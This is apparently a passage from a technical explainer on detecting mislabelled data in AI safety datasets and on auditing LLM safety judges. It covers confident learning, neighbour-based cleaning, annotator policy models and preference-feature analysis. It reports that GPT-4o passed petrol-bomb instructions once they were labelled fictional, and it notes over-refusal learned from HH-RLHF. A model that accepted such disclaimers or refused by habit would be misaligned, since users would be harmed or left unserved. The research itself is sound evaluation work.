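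On the balanced items, the new intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers contained the human-derived value in about 90% of settings, partly because they were very wide, averaging 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. High correlation between repeats also remains a problem. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and a true total error rate of 0.25, the beta-binomial model underestimated the error rate by 0.19 even with ten verdicts per item, only slightly better than the 0.22 for the model it replaces. At ρ = 1 every repeat is a copy, so the error rates can't be recovered however many repeats are collected. The method also requires a judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In seven settings the judge did not, and the model ranked items worse than chance.

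Some LLM judges are less consistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each model three times on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1. Alpha measures reliability and equals 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers commonly look for 0.8. Qwen 3 came close to 0.8 when checking the facts in summaries. Repeated labels from an inconsistent judge add new information, so it's worth measuring ρ on the task at hand before deciding how many to collect.

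Repeating an identical query may also be the wrong comparison with a person's second look, because people never return to an item in quite the same frame of mind. Varying something that shouldn't affect the label is a closer match. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling across prompts and models as well as repeated draws, after finding that small design choices changed the results of business-text labelling by 12 to 85 percentage points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) applies the idea to safety, using about 350 prompts and six judges to check whether each judge keeps its verdict when the same content is paraphrased or translated. If a verdict stays the same across ten identical queries but changes under a paraphrase, it depends on the wording, which the identical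 queries alone could not have shown.

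## Finding wrong labels with a trained model

Most safety datasets hold one label per reply, so an analyst has no second opinion or repeat judgement to compare it with and must use the dataset's other labels instead. If errors are scattered, a model trained on all the labels will learn the general pattern, and any label that departs from its prediction may be wrong. Labels on similar replies can also reveal errors. A reply marked "safe" among near-copies marked "unsafe" is probably mislabelled. Both checks rely on the same labels they are testing, so they need no new labels but can miss errors that follow a pattern.

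### The transition matrix

For binary safety labels, the transition matrix T(x) comes down to two error rates:

α(x) = P(recorded "unsafe" | truly safe, content x)

β(x) = P(recorded "safe" | truly unsafe, content x)

In this general form, the error rates can differ from reply to reply. An error rate can't be estimated from a single label, so most methods drop the x and assume one α and one β for the whole dataset. This assumption holds for annotator A in the earlier example, whose errors are random, but not for annotator B, whose errors all fall on refusals.

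As a compromise, *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) suggests grouping similar texts into a local dataset and treating the matrix as constant within it. That would work for B, provided the grouping put refusals together.

Real safety data probably violates the constant-matrix assumption. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and matched the original label 72.5% of the time. They changed "safe" to "harmful" at a rate of 18.7% for adversarial prompts, which disguise their intent, and 7.0% for other prompts. A single matrix could produce that gap only if harmful prompts were far more common among the adversarial prompts than among the others.

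### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate a constant matrix and find the suspect labels in one procedure, which they released as the software package cleanlab. It needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities:

1. Split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, and rotate until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
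2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability that the model gives to "unsafe" over all items labelled "unsafe", and likewise for "safe".
3. Count confident disagreements. If an item labelled "unsafe" has a probability of "safe" that reaches the "safe" threshold, count it as recorded unsafe but probably safe. If both classes reach their thresholds, the more probable one wins. If neither does, leave the item out of the count.
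4. Scale the counts so that each recorded class adds up to its actual size. Dividing by the total gives the estimated share of every combination of recorded and true label, and from these shares follow α, β and the prevalence of unsafe items.
5. Flag the items counted as disagreements. Alternatively, take the estimated number of errors in each class and flag that many items, starting with those whose recorded label the model finds least probable.

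The thresholds compensate for a model that tends to be more confident about one class. If it rarely gives "unsafe" a high probability, the threshold for "unsafe" is lower.

Suppose a model has learned annotator A's habits perfectly, so it predicts the label "unsafe" with 10% probability for truly safe replies and 90% for truly unsafe ones. A marked 260 replies unsafe, 180 of them correctly. The "unsafe" threshold is the average predicted probability of "unsafe" across those 260 replies, which is (180 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1) / 260, or 65%. The same calculation gives 88% for "safe". The 80 safe replies that A marked unsafe have a 90% probability of "safe", which is above the 88% threshold. The 20 unsafe replies that A marked safe have a 90% probability of "unsafe", which is above the 65% threshold. Confident learning therefore flags all 100 errors and no correct labels.

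Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels if three conditions hold. The error rates must depend only on the true class. Each label must be more likely on items of its own class than on items of any other. Errors in the predicted probabilities must be too small to push an item across a threshold. In the example, the margin for safe replies is small, because the method misses a wrong label on a safe reply if its predicted probability of "safe" falls from 90% to 87%.

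Annotator B breaks the first condition. A model that learns B's habits gives every refusal a 67% chance of "unsafe", every other safe reply 0% and every unsafe reply 100%. The thresholds are 89% for "unsafe" and 95% for "safe", and refusals, at 67% and 33%, reach neither. Confident learning therefore flags nothing and estimates an error rate of zero, although B got 100 labels wrong. A simpler rule, which flags any label to which the model gives a probability below 50%, would do worse, because it would miss B's 100 errors and flag the 50 refusals that B labelled correctly.

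B's habit leaves one clue, because all 150 refusals drop out of the count at step 3. An analyst who read the uncounted items would soon notice what they had in common. If B had marked every refusal unsafe, the model would predict "unsafe" for them with full confidence, so they would not drop out and the analyst would lose this clue.

### Calibration

Detectors that rely on a model's confidence also inherit its miscalibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the items it gives a 70% chance of being unsafe are in fact unsafe. Chibane and colleagues point out that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be underconfident about the rare class, so a detector can flag correct labels on rare items as errors. They illustrate this with artificial data in which one class makes up 10% of the points and each class has five wrong labels. The uncalibrated detector gave its lowest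 trust scores to the rare class, while the calibrated one flagged points from both. Where few replies are unsafe, an uncalibrated detector could therefore lead reviewers to overturn correct "unsafe" labels.

Their remedy is to calibrate the model's probabilities on held-out examples before looking for errors. On a benchmark of 19 text and tabular datasets, whose noisy labels came from simple rules such as keyword matches, classifiers performed significantly better when trained on data filtered by calibrated detectors than on data filtered by uncalibrated ones. But calibration can't correct an error that annotators share. If the held-out labels also mark refusals unsafe, a well-calibrated model will be confident that refusals are unsafe.

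### Comparing each label with its neighbours

Zhu and colleagues avoid training a classifier on the suspect labels. They use an existing language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then find each item's two nearest neighbours and assume that all three items have the same true label. The three items' labels are treated like the labels from three annotators in the Dawid–Skene model, except that all three have the same error rates.

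Let π be the share of items that are truly unsafe, *a* the chance that an unsafe item carries the label "unsafe", and *b* the chance that a safe one does. If errors are independent,

P(an item is labelled "unsafe") = πa + (1 − π)b

P(the item and its nearest neighbour both are) = πa² + (1 − π)b²

P(the item and both neighbours are) = πa³ + (1 − π)b³

The left-hand sides are frequencies we can count, so we have three equations in three unknowns. For annotator A the frequencies would be 26%, 17% and 14.7%, and solving the equations gives the correct values, π = 20%, a = 90% and b = 10%. A mirror-image solution, in which most labels are wrong, also fits. On real data the frequencies are estimates, so the software searches for the values of π, a and b that fit them best.

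To find individual errors, the method scores each item by how well its neighbours' labels match its own, then ranks the items within each recorded class. It uses Bayes' rule to convert the estimated rates into an expected number of errors for each class, and flags that many of the class's lowest-ranked items.

The method assumes that neighbours share a true label, which is a strong assumption for safety data. A reply that explains how to hack a shop and one that refuses to may use mostly the same words. The method also assumes that neighbours' errors are independent, so it fails on systematic errors. If an annotator mislabels a whole group of similar items in the same way, their labels agree and none looks suspicious.

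Partial habits can be worse than complete ones. Suppose the nearest neighbours of refusals are other refusals, two-thirds of which B has marked unsafe. The three frequencies become 30%, 26.7% and 24.4%, and the equations give π = 32%, a = 92% and b = 1%. B in fact wrongly flags 12.5% of safe replies and misses 0% of unsafe ones, but the estimates put these rates at 1% and 8%. The method would then change about 35 labels, of which about 26 would be refusals that B had correctly marked safe and only nine would be real errors. These changes would raise the number of wrong labels from 100 to about 117.

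### Eleven safety datasets

Zhu and colleagues were early to apply these ideas to safety data. They built 11 datasets from five sources. Seven came from the categories of Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments rated for attributes such as toxicity, insults and threats. The other four came from conversations between people and chatbots. The algorithm changed 6.16% of labels on average, from 2.22% for obscenity to 15.11% for Anthropic's Harmless data.

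| Conversation dataset | Estimated share of safe items labelled unsafe | Estimated share of unsafe items labelled safe | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 6.96% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 4.46% |
| Anthropic Harmless, pairs split | 49.8% | 50.2% | 15.11% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 17.4% | 18.7% | 12.36% |

Some of the changes are plainly right. In BeaverTails, the algorithm changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe" on a reply telling the user that they cannot legally hack Amazon for free books. The original label was exactly B's mistake, so the method can catch such errors when they are isolated. Other changes look doubtful, such as relabelling from "unsafe" to "safe" both instructions for siphoning petrol and a reply that blamed autism on vaccine ingredients before conceding that there was no evidence for a link.

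The figure for Anthropic Harmless is high largely because of how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. The original annotators compared two conversations and picked the more harmful one. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even when both were harmful. The estimated matrix is what labelling by coin flip would produce. Most pairs differ only in the chatbot's last reply, so a conversation's nearest neighbour will often be the other conversation in its pair, which has the opposite label. When they kept the pairs intact and checked the comparisons, the algorithm flagged 5.4% of them.

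A similar step probably inflated the Red-Team figure. Zhu and colleagues split long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. In one of the resulting "errors", a user asks for help with a plan and a chatbot asks what kind of help they need. That exchange inherited the label "harmful", although no annotator had judged the exchange itself to be harmful.

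The estimated matrices should also be treated with caution. In the matrix for toxicity in Civil Comments, 29.7% of harmless comments and 77.3% of toxic ones are labelled toxic. At those rates, at least 29.7% of all comments would be labelled toxic whatever the mix of true classes, but only about 14% are. The estimates therefore can't describe the dataset as a whole, though they may come from a rebalanced sample. Zhu and colleagues also report that the matrices are closer to those of error-free labels after cleaning. This would tend to happen whether or not the label changes were right, because the same method estimates the matrices from agreement between neighbours' labels, and cleaning increases that agreement.

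### Testing the flags against human reviewers

Zhu and colleagues ran their main human check on the toxicity labels. In-house annotators reviewed 1,000 comments that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 random comments that it had not flagged. They found 415 errors in the flagged set and 189 in the unflagged set. The paper reports that the algorithm detects 68.7% of errors, which is 415 divided by the total of 604.

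That figure would be the algorithm's recall, the share of all errors that it finds, only if half of the dataset were flagged. In fact the algorithm flagged 4.82% of it. Weighting the two samples by their real sizes gives a very different answer. In 100,000 comments:

- the 4,820 flagged ones contain 4,820 × 0.415, or about 2,000 errors
- the 95,180 unflagged ones contain 95,180 × 0.189, or about 17,990 errors

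Recall is therefore 2,000 / 19,990, or about 10%. This recalculation is not in the paper. It assumes that the reviewers were right, and it implies that a fifth of all the toxicity labels are wrong. That suggests the reviewers and the original raters used different standards, in addition to some plain mistakes. A comment counted as toxic if at least about 30% of its original raters called it toxic, and the in-house annotators may have used a different threshold.

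A flagged comment was still 2.2 times as likely to be mislabeled as an unflagged one, so the flags are useful for deciding what people should reread. But automatically changing the labels of all 1,000 flagged comments would fix 415 errors and create 585, because the reviewers agreed with the original label 585 times. Most of the new errors would come from changes to "toxic". The reviewers agreed with 342 of those 903 changes, compared with 73 of the 97 changes to "non-toxic".

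Zhu and colleagues also estimate that using the flags to find missed toxic comments saves about 90% of human effort. They assume that 3% of all comments are toxic but labelled non-toxic, so reading at random would rarely find one. In their control sample, however, 18.9% of comments had errors. If most of those were missed toxic comments, the saving would be closer to 50%.

In a second check of 200 random items from each of three datasets, including BeaverTails, cleaning raised label accuracy by about five percentage points, even where the labels were already over 90% accurate. This is more encouraging, but five points on 200 items is only ten labels. The human annotator also read ChatGPT's explanations before deciding, so the reference labels weren't independent of a language model.

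### Test sets cleaned by the same algorithm

The other evidence for cleaning is that models trained on the cleaned labels score higher. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on the original and the cleaned data. In the simplest comparison, which used the same kind of labels for training and testing, BERT's accuracy on BeaverTails was 88.4% with the original labels and 92.1% with the cleaned ones. But changing labels to match those of similar texts makes them easier to predict, so the score would probably rise even if many of the changes were wrong.

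They ran a fairer test on only the items where the original and cleaned labels agree. BERT's gain shrank from 3.7 points to 0.4 on BeaverTails and from 5.3 to 1.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The choice of test items still depends on the algorithm, though, because this test leaves out every item whose label the algorithm changed.

Their best answer uses labels from other sources. For the toxicity task, they made one test set in which ChatGPT decided the labels that the algorithm had flagged as possibly wrong, and another from the 2,000 comments that people had reviewed. The scores are F1, which combines the share of toxic comments a model finds with the share of its "toxic" predictions that are right.

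| Test labels | BERT, original training labels | BERT, cleaned | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on disputed items | 65.7% | 73.3% | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Human reviewers | 47.3% | 53.9% | 41.3% | 55.2% |

These gains can't come from testing against the algorithm's own corrections, so they are evidence that training on the cleaned labels helped. They are surprising, though, because reviewers rejected more than half of the corrections they checked. One explanation is that nine in ten of the sampled corrections added the label "toxic". A model trained on them will label more comments toxic, which raises F1 if the original labels marked too few comments toxic by the reviewers' standard. Both test sets also have limits. Half of the human-reviewed comments came from the flagged 4.82%, which exaggerates the effect on the whole dataset. Where ChatGPT relabelled only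 disputed items, errors shared by the original and cleaned labels stayed in the test set.

### Newer detectors

Since then, researchers have mostly worked on getting a better signal from the model. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) uses three Russian text datasets to compare confident learning with dataset cartography, which tracks how a model's predictions for each example change during training. It makes a large difference when the check is done, because a network trained for long enough will fit its wrong labels too. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on data with 39.4% wrong labels. Its predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but from only 0.6% after 40 passes.

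Li and colleagues look for signs of a wrong label that remain after the model has memorised it. For each example they compute the gradient, which lists how much a change in each of the model's parameters would alter its error on that example. They keep only the relative sizes, which show where in the network the label has its effect. The gradient for a cat labelled "dog" then resembles neither those for dogs nor those for correctly labelled cats. The method relabels each example as its closest other class and flags the original label if the new one fits better. On the noisiest human-labelled images, it separated wrong from right labels with an AUC of about 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On text its AUC averaged 0.72, which beat the 0.53 to 0.58 averages of other scores computed from a finished model but is still weak for checking safety labels.

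Their tests also show that confident learning's flags are less reliable when errors follow a pattern. Across 11 sets of noisy images, many with random errors, 85% of its flags were correct on average. When they moved 40% of the labels in the affected classes to a similar class, the figure fell to 77% on a dataset with ten classes and 56% on one with a hundred. Li and colleagues' own method had 95% or 96% of its flags correct in those tests, but on one human-labelled dataset it found only 28% of errors between related classes, compared with 54% of those between unrelated ones. In safety data, the nearest equivalent to errors between related classes would be errors on borderline replies, where annotators are most likely to share a misreading.

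A useful identity from the same paper explains why the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of errors:

share flagged = true error rate × recall / precision

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The flagged share times precision equals the error rate times recall, so the flagged share equals the error rate only when recall and precision match. Zhu and colleagues' toxicity data fit this identity, since 20% × 0.10 / 0.415 gives 4.8%.

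### Audits of safety datasets

Estimates for the same dataset vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran cleanlab on five preference datasets and flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a third of Zhu and colleagues' figure. They flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF, which combines Anthropic's Harmless data with a larger set of comparisons on helpfulness. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model, which scores replies by predicted human preference, on all the HH-RLHF labels. The model's scores conflicted with 25% of those labels.

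| Source | Data | Reference | Labels in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Harmless portion, pairs intact | Similar pairs | 5.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Harmless portion, pairs split | Similar conversations | 15.11% |
| *RLTHF* | HH-RLHF pairs | Reward model trained on the same labels | 25% |
| Pan and colleagues | HH-RLHF, 321,600 samples | Confident learning | 38.97% |

The portions of data differ, but much of the spread probably comes from how the data was prepared. Pan and colleagues report about twice as many samples as the dataset has pairs, so they probably split the pairs, the step that produced the coin-flip matrix in the earlier study. They call the result an estimated noise ratio, and their training method uses such estimates to decide how much data to leave out.

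*RLTHF* went further, reversing the disputed 25% and treating the result as the ground truth for every experiment. A method tested against those labels gets credit for agreeing with the reward model, whether or not the model was right. To support the reversals, the paper reports that a chatbot trained on the reversed labels improved more than one trained on the originals. That suggests the reversals did more good than harm overall, but not that any particular one was correct.

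Other audits start from a safety classifier's apparent mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its classifier's errors on five benchmarks to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. *CourtGuard* reports that BeaverTails annotators mark harmless replies unsafe because the topic is sensitive, and that HarmBench annotators miss violations framed as professional work, such as a journalist's article. If these patterns are as consistent as described, a model trained on the labels would learn them instead of flagging the labels as wrong. However, both audits favour the auditors' own system, and reviewing only disagreements cannot reveal errors that the system shares with the labels.

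Reading a random sample avoids that problem. Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025) audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They first read 400 conversations to devise categories, then labelled a random sample of about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. The chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of the sample. Another 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot had failed, for example by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

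The crowdworkers had no definition of harm. As with PKU-SafeRLHF, their labels may be correct as comparisons but wrong if read as claims that the preferred reply is safe. Such labels would be hard to find with a detector, because preferring a confused reply to a toxic one is a regular pattern that a model can learn. Chehbouni and colleagues found that one model used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful portion alone.

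*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rated the same source as much safer. It classed 6.6% of the preferred replies in 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs as unsafe, and 87.2% of the rejected ones as safe. Those pairs seem to include comparisons about helpfulness, where both replies are usually harmless, so the 6.6% and the human figure of 43.7% come from different material. The human figure has weaknesses too, because Chehbouni and colleagues did the labelling themselves and labelled each conversation only once.

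## Features of the content that explain disagreement

A detector that flags labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data will miss an annotator's habit if the habit is regular enough for a model to learn. If each item has a reference label, an analyst can look for the habit directly by testing whether some property of the text predicts where the annotator disagrees with the reference.

### Testing a feature

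The test has five steps:

1. Record candidate features of each item, such as whether the reply is a refusal or mentions weapons.
2. Fit two models that predict whether the annotator disagrees with the reference, one with the feature and one without it.
3. Compare the two models on held-out items, which played no part in the fitting.
4. Raise the standard of evidence to allow for the number of features tried.
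5. Edit some texts to add or remove the feature, without changing the correct label, and see whether the annotator's label changes.

Both models in step 2 should include the reference label. Annotator C in the earlier example marks a random 12.5% of safe replies unsafe and never errs on unsafe ones. C treats refusals like any other safe reply, but because all refusals are safe and some other replies are not, C disagrees with the reference on 12.5% of refusals and about 9.5% of other replies. This gap makes refusals look like a cause of error. Once both models include the reference label, the refusal feature adds nothing for C.

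The refusal feature greatly improves predictions of disagreement for annotator B, who marks 100 of the 150 refusals unsafe and makes no other errors. One way to score a model is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of disagreement and the outcome, counted as 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement, so lower is better. With only the reference label, the best model gives every safe reply a 12.5% chance of disagreement and scores 0.088. With the refusal feature added, it gives refusals a 67% chance and everything else 0%, and scores 0.033. For annotator A, whose errors are random, the score is 0.09 with or without the feature.

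Testing many features produces false positives. If an analyst screened 483 irrelevant features against A's errors at the usual 5% level, about 24 would look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below about 0.0001. A less strict approach limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features kept. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) takes this approach with features from inside a language model, comparing each with a synthetic copy that has no connection to the outcome. With the limit at 10%, it kept 129 of 512 candidates as predictors of whether a text was positive or negative, and up to about 13 of those could be false.

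### Editing the text

A feature that passes the statistical checks may only be correlated with the real cause of disagreement. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for reward models. If the negative texts in a dataset also contain more typos, anyone comparing average scores will attribute the effect of the typos to negativity.

A language model can help isolate a feature's effect by rewriting each text with only that feature changed, but language models tend to tidy up other things as well. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Whether a review begins with a vowel shouldn't affect a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, the score rose to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin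 with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect of zero.

The same correction could be used for safety labels. Let L be 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". For replies that have the feature, the estimated effect is the average of

L(reply rewritten without the feature, then with it again) − L(reply rewritten without the feature)

The incidental changes cancel out if they are equally likely in both directions and have the same effect whether or not the feature is present. The second condition is doubtful for a yes-or-no label, since a small change affects the label only if the reply is close to the borderline.

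Many plausible explanations of a preference fail when researchers test them by editing the replies. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked language models why a reward model preferred one reply to another, then tested each explanation with two edits. Adding the behaviour named in the explanation to the lower-scoring reply should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring reply should lower its score. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Even explainers that they had trained on test results passed both less than half the time.

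Researchers can test human annotators in much the same way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make chatbots answer assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers labelled 300 answers themselves as a reference. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The reference was essential because the instructions also changed how many errors the answers contained. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The chatbots also refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% normally, so Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison.

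### Annotator Policy Models

Oesterling and colleagues apply much of this procedure to safety labels. Their Annotator Policy Models are small, readable models, each trained to predict one annotator's labels from the concepts present in a text. To build the set of concepts, GPT-4o lists the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, and an algorithm removes near-duplicates and groups the rest. GPT-4o then names each group, so "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This produces 483 concepts.

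An embedding model measures how similar each text is to each concept, and a cut-off turns the similarities into yes-or-no labels. An average text contains about ten concepts. The labels should record only what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, so that any difference between two annotators' models comes from how the annotators judge the same content.

The models come in two forms. The first is non-negative logistic regression. If cⱼ is 1 when concept *j* is present and 0 when it isn't,

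P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

where σ converts the total into a probability. Since no weight can be negative, a concept can only make "unsafe" more likely. In the model of GPT-4o's own labels on BeaverTails, the largest weights are 1.33 for "weaponry" and 1.19 for "substances".

The other form is a list of rules joined by OR, where each rule is a single concept or several joined by AND. GPT-4o's list includes "weaponry" on its own and "substances AND harm" as a pair. A text counts as unsafe if it matches any rule, and safe otherwise. Oesterling and colleagues justify this one-sided design by arguing that people call a text unsafe because of what it contains, not because it lacks harmless material such as travel advice.

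All the models use the same concepts, so an analyst can compare them directly. To see how an annotator's labels differ from the experts' gold labels, the analyst fits one model to each set of labels and lists the rules that appear only in the annotator's model.

### Tests on LLM judges

Oesterling and colleagues first modelled five LLM judges and the original labels of two datasets. The table gives the share of held-out labels that each model predicted correctly.

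| Source of labels | BeaverTails, regression | BeaverTails, rules | WildGuardMix, regression | WildGuardMix, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 74% | 77% |
| Qwen2-7B | 73% | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 73% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Original dataset labels | 90% | 91% | 76% | 77% |

The paper's abstract reports the accuracy as above 80%, but this holds for three of the five judges on BeaverTails and none on WildGuardMix. The rules predicted only 47% to 78% of the judges' "unsafe" labels.

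The policy models mispredicted their own judge's labels on 17% to 29% of BeaverTails items, while any two judges disagreed on 10% to 20%. Another judge's labels are therefore often a better predictor of a judge's labels than its own policy model is. When two policy models differ, the cause may be poor fit rather than a real difference between the judges.

Oesterling and colleagues tested whether the method can find a real difference by creating one. They told GPT-4o to label texts as "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and as "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. As expected, the concepts found only in Alice's model were all about drugs, and those found only in Bob's were all about weapons. This was a fairly easy test, because each instruction covered a whole topic and the vocabulary had many concepts for both topics. A misreading that affected a few replies in a hundred would be harder to detect.

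In another test, GPT-4o made small changes to texts that a judge had marked unsafe. The changes were designed to flip the policy model's prediction to "safe". If the changed concepts were the judge's real reasons, the judge's label should flip too. The judge and its policy model gave the same label to most of the edited texts.

However, some of the edits removed the harm. One turned advice on posting a bomb into advice on posting a gift, and any competent judge would relabel that, whatever its policy. A better test of a judge's biases would change something that shouldn't affect the label. One edit did this by accident, when GPT-4o left instructions for a petrol bomb intact and added a note calling them fictional. The judge, also GPT-4o, changed its label from "unsafe" to "safe".

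### What the DICES raters were judging

Oesterling and colleagues then studied human raters using DICES, a set of 350 conversations between users and chatbots. All 123 raters labelled every conversation, giving 43,050 labels. Safety experts supplied the gold labels. The raters' task was to judge the chatbot's replies, even if the user had said something harmful.

For this dataset, the researchers made a new list of 54 concepts that separates the user's behaviour from the chatbot's. It includes "user: discussing potential action", "model: changing the subject" and "model: asking follow-up questions". A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, decided which concepts applied to each conversation. The researchers fitted a list of rules to each rater's labels and compared each list with one fitted to the gold labels.

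Some raters marked conversations unsafe when the user's message was harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. This resembles annotator B's mistake, and Oesterling and colleagues class it as an operational failure. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected when it asked follow-up questions about harmful topics, which might encourage the user to continue. The researchers attribute both objections to policy ambiguity, because the policy doesn't make clear whether deflecting or asking a question is acceptable. The gold label was "safe" in their examples of all three patterns.

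But a rule can't by itself establish why raters disagree, only what they disagree about, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge of their models. A rater who forgot to judge only the reply could produce the same rule as one who thinks a friendly answer to a hateful message is harmful. Showing raters some firm refusals of harmful requests would help distinguish these two raters, since only one who was judging the user's message should mark the refusals unsafe.

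### How far to trust the rules

Oesterling and colleagues don't report accuracy on held-out labels for individual DICES raters. Their held-out results cover LLM judges and the original labels of two datasets, and their resampling checks on DICES cover demographic groups. They also don't correct for the number of possible rules, show edited conversations to raters, or count how many raters followed each pattern. The DICES findings on individuals are therefore plausible hypotheses that still need to go through steps 3 to 5 of the test.

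Chance alone could produce many rules when each rater has labelled only 350 conversations. The 54 concepts can form 1,431 pairs. If each pair occurs in three conversations that the experts marked safe, and a rater flips 10% of labels at random, the chance that the rater flips all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. On average, 1.4 pairs would then look like perfect rules for "unsafe". Across 123 such raters, that makes about 176 false rules. This is only a rough illustration, because real concepts don't occur this evenly and the fitting procedure penalises long lists. A rule that recurs across many raters would be far more convincing, so the missing counts matter.

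The features can also be wrong. Language models helped to write the concepts and decided where they applied, and mistakes at either stage can hide an annotator's habit. Suppose a model recognises only 120 of the 150 refusals in the earlier example. B marked about 80 of those 120 unsafe, and the feature would explain those errors. B's other 20 errors would be scattered among the 880 replies the model didn't recognise as refusals, and would look like random error at a rate of about 2%.

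A concept missing from the vocabulary is a worse problem. The 483-concept list includes "inability to refuse" and "refusal of intimidation", but has no entry for a chatbot declining a request. With that list, B's habit could at best appear as rules about the topics of the refused requests. The DICES list does include refusals.

The one-sided design also makes leniency hard to see. Alice's acceptance of weapons shows up only as an absence of weapon rules. A missing rule can represent an annotator who excuses a whole topic, but not one who judges a text safer because of something else in it, as GPT-4o did with the note about fiction. A model with no negative weights can't directly represent a disclaimer that makes a text seem safer. It can only lower the weights of other concepts or drop their rules. All three patterns reported for DICES involve raters who were stricter than the experts, which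 is what a search for extra "unsafe" rules would find.

Leniency of this kind is common among LLM judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges to compare a reply with an otherwise identical copy that began with an apology. The two were equally safe, so the right answer was a tie. Nine judges favoured the apologetic copy, and its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 39 to 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the original by 49 points. The judges dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

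Checking how often a judge agrees with people may not reveal this bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time. Oesterling and colleagues allow a meaningful negative as a separate concept in the vocabulary. An analyst could therefore add "the reply has no disclaimer", but only after suspecting that disclaimers matter.

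### Features found in preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use an algorithm to find the features, so nobody has to guess them in advance. For each pair of replies in a preference dataset, they subtract one reply's embedding from the other's, then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few active features, here about four out of 32.

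The features start out as numbers without names. GPT-5 looks at five pairs of replies in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the replies apart. A smaller model then uses the description to label 300 held-out pairs. The feature is kept only if these labels correlate with its values after a Bonferroni correction, and on average about 20 of the 32 features passed. For each of these, a logistic regression estimates

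P(first reply chosen) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

where zⱼ is how much more strongly the first reply shows feature *j* than the second does, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths. Including length stops the model from crediting a feature with an advantage that really belongs to longer replies.

Preferences about refusals differed sharply between datasets. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, replies that refused the request were 31 percentage points less likely to win. In HH-RLHF, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing were 14 points less likely to win. A developer who used LMArena votes as safety labels would introduce a large systematic error. The votes themselves weren't mistakes, because users weren't applying a safety policy. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. On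 a safety benchmark where random guessing would score 25%, training on the relabeled data raised a reward model's score from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

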